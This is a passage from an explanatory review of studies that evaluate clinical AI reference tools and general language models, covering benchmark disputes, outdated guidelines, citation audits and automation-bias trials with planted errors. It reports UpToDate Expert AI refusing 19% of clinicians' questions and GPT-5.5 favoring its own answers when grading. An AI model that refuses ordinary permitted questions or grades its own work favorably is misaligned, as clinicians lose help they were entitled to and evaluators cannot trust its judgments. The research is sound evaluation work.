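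*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026 with newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The reviews and the researchers' replies, published as *Peer Review File* (2026), explain the other changes. One reviewer objected that the models might have seen the public questions in training, and that an OpenAI model had graded the answers on an OpenAI benchmark where another OpenAI model came first. In response, the team used models from three companies as graders and added a test with human raters.

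That test used 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer.

The general models outscored the clinical tools on all three tests. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on the exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate Expert AI. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, while the clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. On the clinicians' own questions, the general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate Expert AI. Google's AI search summaries, which the team added as a baseline,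 averaged 3.27.

The first two results are weak evidence. The models may have seen the questions before, and the team reused clinical-tool answers collected between September and November 2025 when it switched to general models from February 2026. The team used updated versions of the clinical tools only in the third test, which used the clinicians' questions. The reviewer wanted this test to be the primary evidence, and the authors agreed.

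All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall, but they often differed on individual answers. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although about nine in ten pairs of scores were within a point of each other. OpenEvidence's main weakness was clarity, where it averaged 2.84. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the questions. The team found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or invented claims, but with only 100 questions, it could easily have missed a difference in rare, serious errors.

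The physicians' optional comments on low-scoring answers are more informative about safety. The researchers sorted 101 of these comments into types of error, and some comments fitted several types. Incomplete content came up 55 times, safety-critical omissions 33 times and factual errors 20 times. OpenEvidence accounted for 12 of the 33 safety-critical omissions, more than any other system. The researchers devised the categories afterwards and not every low score had a comment, so the counts are only a rough guide.

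OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and called for a public apology. It argued that the general models had trained on the test questions, and that the authors had not explained how they chose the 100 private ones. It also alleged a hidden conflict of interest, saying the authors had asked for API access to power their own medical AI and published the paper after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests. The 2025 version lists consulting for Google among Oermann's interests.

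Wolters Kluwer objected that the study used a small sample and no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer, and that others could not reproduce it. Bonis told Palmer that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance", meaning that they favor answers like their own. The complaints about training data and AI graders are fair for MedQA and HealthBench, but they do not explain the result on the private questions, which human physicians marked.

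### The OpenEvidence query study

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached other researchers about a new comparison, Palmer reports. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search on. It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. An AI model lightly reworded them to protect privacy.

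The raters were 149 practising US physicians, who made 1,156 comparisons on questions matched to their specialties. For each comparison, they saw two answers side by side, in the same format and without the systems' names, and chose the better one for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, or called the two about equal. In the main analysis they saw no citations, because citation style could reveal the system.

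OpenEvidence came first on all five. On accuracy, physicians preferred its answer to GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5's in 14.7%, and rated the rest about equal. OpenEvidence's wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, averaged over its three rivals. That lead shrinks to 9.6 points if only answers rated "much better" count as wins, so many of the differences were small. Physicians also tended to favour longer answers, and GPT-5.5's were usually shorter than OpenEvidence's. Length doesn't account for OpenEvidence's lead, though, because it was still 17.2 points ahead on accuracy when its answer was shorter.

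None of the authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and Feng ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. But the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.8% responded. Those who did may differ from the rest, for instance by being keener on AI. Familiarity seems to have helped OpenEvidence a little. Its lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 points among those without one.

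### Why the three disagree

| | NOHARM | *Nature Medicine* comparison | OpenEvidence query study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 Stanford consultations and 1,000 variants | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, 100 asked of NYU Langone's GPT | 620 asked of OpenEvidence, plus 187 from HealthBench |
| Who marked the answers | AI grader using experts' ratings | AI graders; 12 physicians for the GPT questions | 149 physicians |
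| What they judged | Harmful advice and omissions | Correct choices, criteria met, or quality from 1 to 4 | Which of two answers was better |
| Access to clinical tools | API | Web browser | API |
| Clinical tools' answers date from | May–June 2026 | September 2025–February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Who did better | Clinical tools | General models | OpenEvidence |

Both sets of clinicians' queries came from people who had already chosen one of the competing products. General models did better on the questions NYU Langone's clinicians had asked a version of GPT, and OpenEvidence did better on the questions its own users had asked it. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may use general models and OpenEvidence for different purposes. Oermann told Palmer that his clinicians' questions were short, while those in the OpenEvidence study were far longer. The effect of length is hard to judge, because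 the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are all a sentence or less.

Two of the studies drew on HealthBench and still disagreed, so the choice of questions cannot be the whole explanation. In one, AI graders using a list of criteria scored OpenEvidence about 25 points below GPT-5.2. In the other, physicians comparing pairs of answers preferred OpenEvidence to all three general models, though by a smaller margin than on questions from its own users. The studies used different versions of the systems and different samples of questions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the judges, but it suggests that the grading method matters. When Feng and colleagues had AI models judge the same pairs as the physicians, the models generally agreed on the winner but often ranked the other systems differently, and GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers.

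Results may also depend on whether researchers used a tool through an API or a browser. Both studies that favoured clinical tools used an API, and the one that didn't favour them used a browser. Wu and colleagues also typed the 100 main cases into several products by hand in April and May, and every product they could test both ways did worse by hand than through its API. Updates in the weeks between the tests might explain some of the difference. Still, clinicians normally type their questions on screen, so API scores may overstate how well the tools perform for them.

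NOHARM is the most useful of the three for assessing patient safety. A physician comparing two answers can prefer one even when both are dangerous, and an overall quality score mixes safety with clarity. In NOHARM, experts decided in advance which actions could harm the patient and how badly, and no vendor chose the cases. Its advantage is smaller for a quick dosing question, because its cases require a full plan for a problem that a primary care doctor found difficult.

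The rankings also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenEvidence released its current models and announced that Darwin, the research preview, had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Two months earlier, its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, had told Palmer that researchers given access by the company should not use multiple-choice benchmarks.

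NOHARM and the NYU Langone physicians' comments both point to omissions as the main problem, and omissions are especially hard for a reader to catch.

### Triage and the early evaluations

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, tested OpenEvidence on a single kind of decision, how urgently patients needed care. Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms only and one with objective clinical data. Varying the patients' demographics and other context in each version produced 960 prompts, half describing clear cases and half borderline ones.

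OpenEvidence was right in 71.3% of the clear cases where it gave a recommendation. It rated 12.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. An earlier study using the same prompts found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, did this in 51.6% of emergencies. OpenEvidence also rated 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home as needing more urgent care, about the same rate as ChatGPT Health. Overestimating urgency is safer for an individual patient than underestimating it, but it could fill emergency departments with people who don't need emergency care.

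The most useful finding for clinicians is that OpenEvidence underrated 25% of the emergencies when the prompt gave only symptoms, and none when it included objective data. The apixaban question also lacked objective data, since it left out the patient's weight and creatinine. OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of urgency in 65 of the 960 responses, all to symptom-only prompts about patients who needed routine care or none. Jia and colleagues count these refusals separately from right and wrong answers. A refusal gives the doctor no false advice, but it may delay a decision.

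All 960 responses come from 30 scenarios, so they are much less informative than 960 unrelated cases would be. The ChatGPT Health figures come from an earlier experiment, and either product may have changed since.

The review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* searched the literature up to January 2026 and found only 11 peer-reviewed studies of OpenEvidence, most of them narrow. The tool did best on structured questions that guidelines cover, and its accuracy varied on complex cases. The studies found no invented citations, and *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed none among 4,979. But the review found that OpenEvidence sometimes misinterpreted the sources it cited.

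The review also reports that OpenEvidence often reinforced clinicians' decisions instead of changing them. This could limit the harm from wrong answers, because they would rarely change the treatment, but it could also make clinicians more confident in decisions that were already wrong.

### From a test score to a patient

These tests measure how often answers are wrong on questions chosen by researchers, using a particular definition of "wrong". Even the best of these rates cannot simply replace the invented 2% in the worked example, because the Stanford physicians picked cases for their clinical significance, while many everyday questions are simpler. The strict grader also counts omissions that a doctor would fill in without thinking. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of harm in real care.

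No test of this kind can measure the later steps in the example, because nobody acts on the answers. Even correct advice can go unused. In a randomised study that Wu and colleagues ran on the same cases, physicians often left out good recommendations the AI had given them.

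## Tests with revised guidelines and misread sources

In 2025, US heart associations lowered the threshold for starting drugs in patients with mildly raised blood pressure (130–139 over 80–89 mmHg) from a 10% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to 7.5%. They also introduced a new risk calculator. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case based on this change, a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4%. The new guideline recommends that he take a drug as well as change his habits, whereas the old one recommended only the change in habits.

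An AI clinical reference tool could still give the old advice for any of three reasons. The model may have relied on the 10% threshold it learned in training. The search may have retrieved the old guideline. Or the model may have received the new guideline but not fully applied it, for instance by quoting the 7.5% threshold and then recommending lifestyle changes alone. A physician would see the same wrong advice in each case, but the remedies differ. A newer model may fix the first problem and a cleaner index may fix the second, but the third can persist even with both.

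Even a tool that made none of these mistakes could lag behind the evidence. Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) report in *GUIDE* that guideline bodies typically take more than two years to update their advice.

### What the model learned in training

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models' recall of guidelines that have changed. They collected guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, and linked each one to earlier versions by the same organisation. They then used LLMs to pick out recommendations that had changed and write a multiple-choice question about each. The resulting benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 questions. The options for each are the new recommendation, the old one, two other plausible choices and "I do not know".

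Without search, GPT-5 chose the new recommendation 70.7% of the time and the old one 15.1%. GPT-4.1 did about as well. Some small open models chose the old recommendation in about a quarter of cases. GPT-4o gave a "don't know" answer 36.7% of the time.

Vendors often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidelines appear less often in training text than older ones, which other papers have cited for years. A guideline published a year before the cutoff may therefore still be poorly represented in the model.

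When asked what an earlier edition had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance. A doctor reading an old record may need this information to tell whether a treatment was standard at the time. The researchers also asked models whether a recommendation matched the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would change once, in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so in 3.6% of cases and followed no coherent pattern over time in 78.2%.

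These figures are a poor guide to how often a clinician would get outdated advice today, because vendors have since released stronger models and every question names a guideline and its year, which few clinicians would do. The questions also vary in how much they matter to patients. One is about how a radiotherapy department should introduce electronic checklists.

Search tools did not reliably improve accuracy. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of tools and fell to 76.6% with another. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed with either. In one failure, the search found the correct Spanish guideline on follow-up for a type of digestive tumour, but the model still chose the wrong answer. Guan and colleagues attribute this mainly to conflicting information in other documents the search returned.

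### What the search fetched

Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, measured the effect of giving a model an outdated document. They compared the US pages of *BMJ Best Practice*, an edited reference similar to UpToDate, from December 2025 with those from September 2026. Editors had revised 283 topics in that time, and 140 of the revisions changed the clinical advice.

Their method can produce new test questions whenever the guidance changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, compares two editions of a page and lists changes to the guidance, such as new diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs or dose limits, ignoring changes in wording. After automated checks, it writes patient cases in which the difference affects what the doctor should do, such as the case of the man with the 8.4% risk. The marking criteria come from the new edition, whereas NOHARM's marking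 scheme required physicians to rate thousands of possible actions. The team produced 630 cases this way. Recent changes are less likely to be in a model's training data than questions that have been public for years.

The team tested seven Gemini models. With no documents, their plans followed the new guidance in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised page by 15.0 points. When given the old page, every model scored well below its result with no documents.

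That last result points to a risk for RAG systems. A model answering from memory sometimes gives the new advice, but one that has just been given the old page tends to follow it. Relying on the supplied text usually makes these tools safer, but it makes them less safe when that text is outdated. Keeping old editions out of the index is therefore a safety measure.

A current document can also be the wrong one if it comes from another country. In one of the team's cases, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of heart disease. The US page recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, because of her age and diabetes. The international page, which follows UK guidance, does not routinely recommend one, because her risk is low. Across 731 such pairs, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US version than on the international one. Giving the models the right regional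 page cut the difference to 5.4 points.

Gemini models found the changes in guidance, wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, so a mistake at one step may go unnoticed at the next. Specialists did not check each case. The automated grader gave the same mark as physicians on 89% of 200 general cases, but Bergamaschi and colleagues say it still needs separate validation on the cases about updated guidance. BMJ's licence prevents them from releasing the cases, so other researchers can't rerun the test.

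### When the new guideline is in hand

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the third cause by giving models the new guidance directly. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, released in October 2026, uses the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues assembled, but keeps only pairs in which the later document directly revised the earlier one and both full texts were available. GPT-5 listed 1,849 changed recommendations, and a second GPT-5 pass checked each one against both documents and kept 1,709. The most common type, with 541 cases, was a recommendation that the old guideline lacked. Others changed a dose, a threshold, the strength of the advice or the patients it covered.

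The researchers set up three conditions:

- **Closed-book:** the model sees only the clinical topic and has to give current advice from memory.
- **Prior-only:** it also sees the old recommendation and its year, but nothing from the new guideline.
- **Full-evidence:** it sees the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, with the year of each, and an instruction to update the advice.

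The main results come from the full-evidence condition, where errors cannot be due to memory or search. GPT-5 graded each answer on three yes-or-no questions. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the direction of the change. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporated the revision only if it included every clinically important part, such as who qualifies, the dose and how strongly the guideline recommends the treatment.

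| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (small open model) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B (open medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the 14 models, but its answers still left out or distorted part of the revision in 22.1% of cases. Many of those answers were incomplete but otherwise acceptable. Clinically wrong answers (the middle column) matter more for patient safety. Sol gave them for 8.4% of the revisions, even though the prompt contained the evidence for the right answer. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but the gap between how often they recognised a revision and how often they fully incorporated it did not shrink significantly.

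### One revision, from 2021 to 2025

Guan and colleagues print a guideline revision that shows how an answer can be current and still incomplete. The revision, from the collection used to build ChronoEvo, concerns patients whose rectal cancer seems to have disappeared after treatment before planned surgery. Doctors can operate anyway or "watch and wait", monitoring the patient closely and operating only if the cancer returns.

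In 2021, the Spanish Society of Medical Oncology and two partner groups said they could not formally recommend watch-and-wait and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. Their 2025 guideline says that, for patients with a thoroughly documented complete response, watch-and-wait has results comparable to those of surgery and doctors should present it as an option.

Suppose a doctor asks about this and gets one of three answers, all invented here:

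1. "Offer watch-and-wait as an alternative to surgery if the patient has a well-documented complete response." This fully incorporates the revision.
2. "Watch-and-wait is now an accepted option after initial treatment for rectal cancer." This recognises the change but omits the condition. A patient who still has a tumour could miss an operation that they need.
3. "Watch-and-wait is an option for patients with a complete response, but only in a clinical trial." This keeps the old restriction, so a doctor with no trial to offer might not mention the alternative to major surgery.

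All three could carry a link to the 2025 guideline, and the second reads as confidently as the first.

### Which old content remains, and whether prompting removes it

Zeng and colleagues studied these failures with Qwen3-4B, the small open model, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for Sol. Old content survived most often when a guideline had adjusted an existing recommendation. It remained in 10.7% of answers when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice, 10.6% when it had widened the group of eligible patients, and 9.2% when it had narrowed that group, compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was entirely new. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for text length and the years between editions. Adjusted recommendations probably had higher rates because the model had an older version to repeat.

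When a guideline had replaced one recommendation with another, 94.5% of answers recognised the change, but only 41.1% fully incorporated it. Answers fully incorporated the change most often (72.0%) when the guideline had withdrawn a recommendation. However, the variation across all 12 types of revision could be due to chance.

Old content explains only a small part of the problem. It remained in 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers, while 41.5% were incomplete. Common errors included leaving out a condition, giving the wrong strength of recommendation and applying the advice to the wrong patients. The second answer about rectal cancer has this kind of error, although it contains nothing from the 2021 guideline.

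The researchers then told the model to prioritize the new evidence over conflicting older guidance. Retained old content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and answers that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation of the new evidence hardly changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%, which is within the range of chance. Telling a model which document to prioritize does little for answers that already follow the right document but omit one of its conditions.

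### How far to trust the ChronoEvo figures

Two physicians, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, reviewed 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's marks. They judged that 92.3% recognised the revision and 52.0% fully incorporated it. GPT-5 had judged that 57.3% fully incorporated it, so it was slightly more lenient than the physicians. Of the 144 answers that the physicians considered incomplete, 61 (42%) were also clinically wrong. The sample included 50 cases chosen to add particular types of revision, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. However, Sol's results suggest a similar proportion, since 38% of its incomplete answers were clinically wrong if all its clinically wrong answers were also incomplete.

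GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so one misunderstanding could affect all three stages. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap between recognition and full incorporation was almost the same (31.4 points, compared with 32.3). That is reassuring, although OpenAI makes both graders.

The test is easier than real use because the researchers gave each model the relevant passages and said that the advice needed updating, whereas a clinical tool has to find the passages itself. But they also made it harder by putting the old recommendation in the prompt, which a tool with a well-maintained index would often avoid. ChronoEvo did not test OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI or any other clinical product, so its rates show what the underlying models can get wrong, not how often a particular tool does.

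### Misreading a source that has not changed

A model can also misapply a guideline that nobody has revised. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested this on 3,200 further cases. Without documents, Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans departed from the guidance in 16.9% of cases. The rate fell to 7.6% when the team supplied the correct *BMJ Best Practice* page in full, and to 3.8% when they supplied only the relevant section. Most of these departures were minor or moderate. With the full page, 0.34% of plans had a major error, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency.

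The model did worse with the full page mainly because the page covers many kinds of patient. In one case, a patient has back pain, a weak foot and a reduced ankle reflex. The guidance calls for an immediate MRI scan because these are signs of nerve damage. The model usually ordered the scan when given only the relevant section, but when given the full page it usually postponed or declined the scan, applying a rule meant for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks.

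A short extract can fail in the opposite way. In a case of Crohn's disease with an abnormal channel near the anus, the section on investigations led the model to order every required test but leave out the antibiotics, which were in the section on treatment. RAG systems run both risks when they split documents into passages. The team used a model to sort the errors into types, and no clinician checked the sorting.

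### A real citation and a supporting one

The plan that postponed the MRI scan could have cited the correct page, in which case it would have passed a check that only confirmed the page exists.

Lotan and colleagues audited 4,979 OpenEvidence references, using 150 standard prompts across five specialties. They confirmed no fabrications, an improvement on early chatbots, which often invented papers. They found attribution errors in three abstracts, and most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. But they did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's clinical claims. An answer could cite ten genuine trials, misreport every result, and still get a perfect score in this audit.

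In a 2025 *Nature Communications* study, Stanford researchers used software called SourceCheckup to split each model's answer into separate statements and check whether the cited web pages supported them. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Those models are now old, so the figures should not be applied to current clinical tools.

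The newer ChronoEvo and Google tests supplied the right source and checked the advice. Sol was clinically wrong in 8.4% of ChronoEvo's cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash departed from the full page in 7.6% of Google's. These rates are not comparable with Stanford's 30%, because a statement can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, for example when a model gives a correct fact from memory but cites a loosely related paper. Such a statement may not harm the patient, but the physician can't verify it from the link.

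To measure how well sources support a clinical tool's answers, reviewers would need to sample the answers, open the source for each statement, and record whether it supports, contradicts or does not address the statement. They would also have to look for missing conditions. The statement that watch-and-wait is now an accepted option has some support in the 2025 guideline, but it is unsafe without the conditions in the rest of the sentence.

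### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A tool can cite a real paper and describe it accurately, but if the paper has been retracted, it is still no basis for treatment. The paper's text usually doesn't show the retraction, because journals retract papers after publishing them.

Language models are poor at identifying retracted articles from memory. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models, without internet access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong, even if detailed. False claims of retraction were rare. Given titles and abstracts alone, the models produced 28 in a comparison set of 34,070 sound articles.

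A tool with internet access can still cite retracted papers if it does not check for retractions. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers (report reproduced in the AI Incident Database). Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned the retractions. In the test by Labenbacher and colleagues, OpenEvidence's answers were fully accurate for only 2 of 13 retracted papers.

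Citing retracted papers should be easier to fix than misreading sources, because publishers and independent databases such as Retraction Watch record retractions, and software can check those records before citing a paper. Consensus has since added retraction data from several such sources to its search engine.

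## Experiments on clinicians who are shown wrong answers

Vendors rely on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes, and the worked example used an invented figure of 70% for how often they do. The real rate is hard to measure in a clinic because most answers are right and nobody knows which ones are wrong until someone reviews them. Researchers have therefore planted errors in AI advice and observed how clinicians responded.

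### How a planted-error experiment works

Researchers write patient cases (vignettes) for which experts have agreed on the right answer. They collect AI advice on each case and alter some of it to include a mistake that a model might plausibly make. They then randomly assign clinicians to work through the cases with either the original or the altered advice. Graders score the clinicians' answers without knowing which version each one saw. If the two groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference.

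The difference between clinicians' scores with sound advice and with flawed advice reflects the effects of both. Suppose clinicians average 85% with sound advice and 73% with flawed advice. If they would have averaged 80% without AI, flawed advice lowered their average by 7 points and sound advice raised it by 5. If they would have averaged 74%, flawed advice lowered it by only 1 point. Separating the two effects requires a group working without AI.

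Much of the earlier work concerned software that reads medical images. Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists on mammograms and found that their accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) counts that experiment among several small or weakly designed studies, which suggest that relying on AI can do harm but don't establish how much.

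*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a larger American study that did compare clinicians with their own unaided work. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians in 13 states cases of acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used restored little of the lost accuracy.

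### Trained physicians, with errors in half the cases

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues applied the design to a chatbot in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's suggestions and consult ordinary references. Half the physicians received unaltered suggestions for all six vignettes. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the vignettes.

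In one case, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity. The physicians had received no such test result, so a careful reader could have caught the error from either the antibodies or the missing test.

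The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Bihorac gives the same two average scores for the final version, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

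Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the adjusted loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed suggestion was probably even larger.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias. It can't show whether training reduced the bias, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done worse. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, nevertheless reads the trial as evidence that training made no difference. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may come from missing the help of correct AI answers rather than from being misled by wrong ones.

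*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomised 111 medical students and included a group that saw no AI explanation. Misleading explanations made students less accurate than that group, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. The students were novices, with less knowledge than experienced clinicians to check the explanations against.

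The worked example needs a catch rate, which none of these results provides. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that comes closer. Junior clinicians were asked to find hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, in medical information from GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes in the scenario were higher.

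The worked example assumes that clinicians catch 70% of the first tool's errors, and so miss 3,000 of the 10,000 that bear on a decision. If they caught only 15.8%, they would miss 8,420, and injuries would rise from 120 to about 337. The 15.8% rate is pessimistic for experienced doctors and for obvious errors such as a tenfold overdose, but 70% now looks optimistic for junior staff reading fluent text outside their specialty.

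*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on 225 physicians, found that expertise alone did not reliably protect them from harmful AI advice.

### A warning light from three other models

A follow-up trial tested whether a warning on the screen could help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians, again with AI training, who worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this time both groups saw them. Only the treatment group saw the warning, which had two parts:

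- **A general cue:** a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, meant to give physicians a realistic expectation before they read its advice.
- **A cue for each case:** a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three LLMs from different model families rated the recommendation, and the display showed the average.

The second cue directs attention, so a physician who cannot check everything can read a green recommendation quickly and spend the time saved on a red one. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. Because the trial tested the cues together, it cannot show which of them worked. It also had no group with error-free advice, so it cannot show what share of the errors' harm to scores the cues prevented.

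The abstract doesn't report separate results for cases in which the rating was wrong, which are the cases that carry the risk. Suppose the tool recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban for the 82-year-old woman who should take 5 mg, and all three raters make the same mistake about the dosing rule. They score the answer 90, 85 and 80, so the physician sees a green light and an average of 85, and has more reason to trust the wrong dose than she would without the light. This is a common-cause failure, as described earlier.

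An average can also hide a useful objection. If two raters give scores of 95 and 90 and a third gives 25, the average is 70, but the physician would learn more from being told that one rater strongly disagreed.

Testing with planted errors probably makes this remedy look more effective than it is. When a person inserts ALS into an otherwise sound analysis of myasthenia gravis, other models have no particular tendency to make the same error. Similar models are more likely to share the errors that ChatGPT makes unaided, and those shared errors would get a green light in practice.

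A red light can also be wrong, and the share of red lights that are wrong depends on how common errors are. Suppose a hypothetical rating system turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of sound ones. In a trial where half the answers are wrong, 1,000 answers would produce 400 correct red lights and 50 false alarms, so 89% of red lights would be right. If 2% of answers were wrong, as might happen in a clinic, the same number of answers would produce 16 correct red lights and 98 false alarms, and 14% of red lights would be right. Clinicians who see about six false alarms for every correct red light may soon stop looking at the ratings or discard good advice.

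### Good advice that physicians leave out

Physicians also lose out by ignoring AI advice that is right. Wu and colleagues studied this with the cases from their NOHARM benchmark. They recruited 101 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) from across the United States, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. The trial was a crossover, meaning that each physician worked under all three conditions:

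- **Conventional resources:** internet search and reference works, but no AI tools.
- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models at the time.
- **Any resource:** whatever the physician liked, including commercial clinical AI tools.

Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each condition, in an order that varied between participants. The benchmark's automated grader scored the resulting 606 plans the same way it scored the models' answers. The researchers planted no errors in GPT-5.4's advice, so any mistakes the physicians saw in it were the model's own.

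Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Many physicians with access to AI made little use of it. Physicians wrote to the GPT-5.4 assistant in 222 case sessions, sending an average of 1.8 messages, and those who sent more did no better. The gap in scores between physicians who used AI and those who didn't was larger than the gap between conditions, but that comparison is unreliable because skill and case difficulty may have influenced who turned to AI.

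Physicians with AI still scored below many models working alone. The chat records showed that physicians had left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had kept their own plans and added everything the assistant recommended, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. Each set of plans therefore contained useful recommendations that the other lacked.

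The records don't show why physicians left things out. Some may have disagreed with the advice or skimmed past it. Others may have thought a step too obvious to type, and the strict grader would have counted that as an omission. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media and mailing lists, and nothing they wrote affected a patient.

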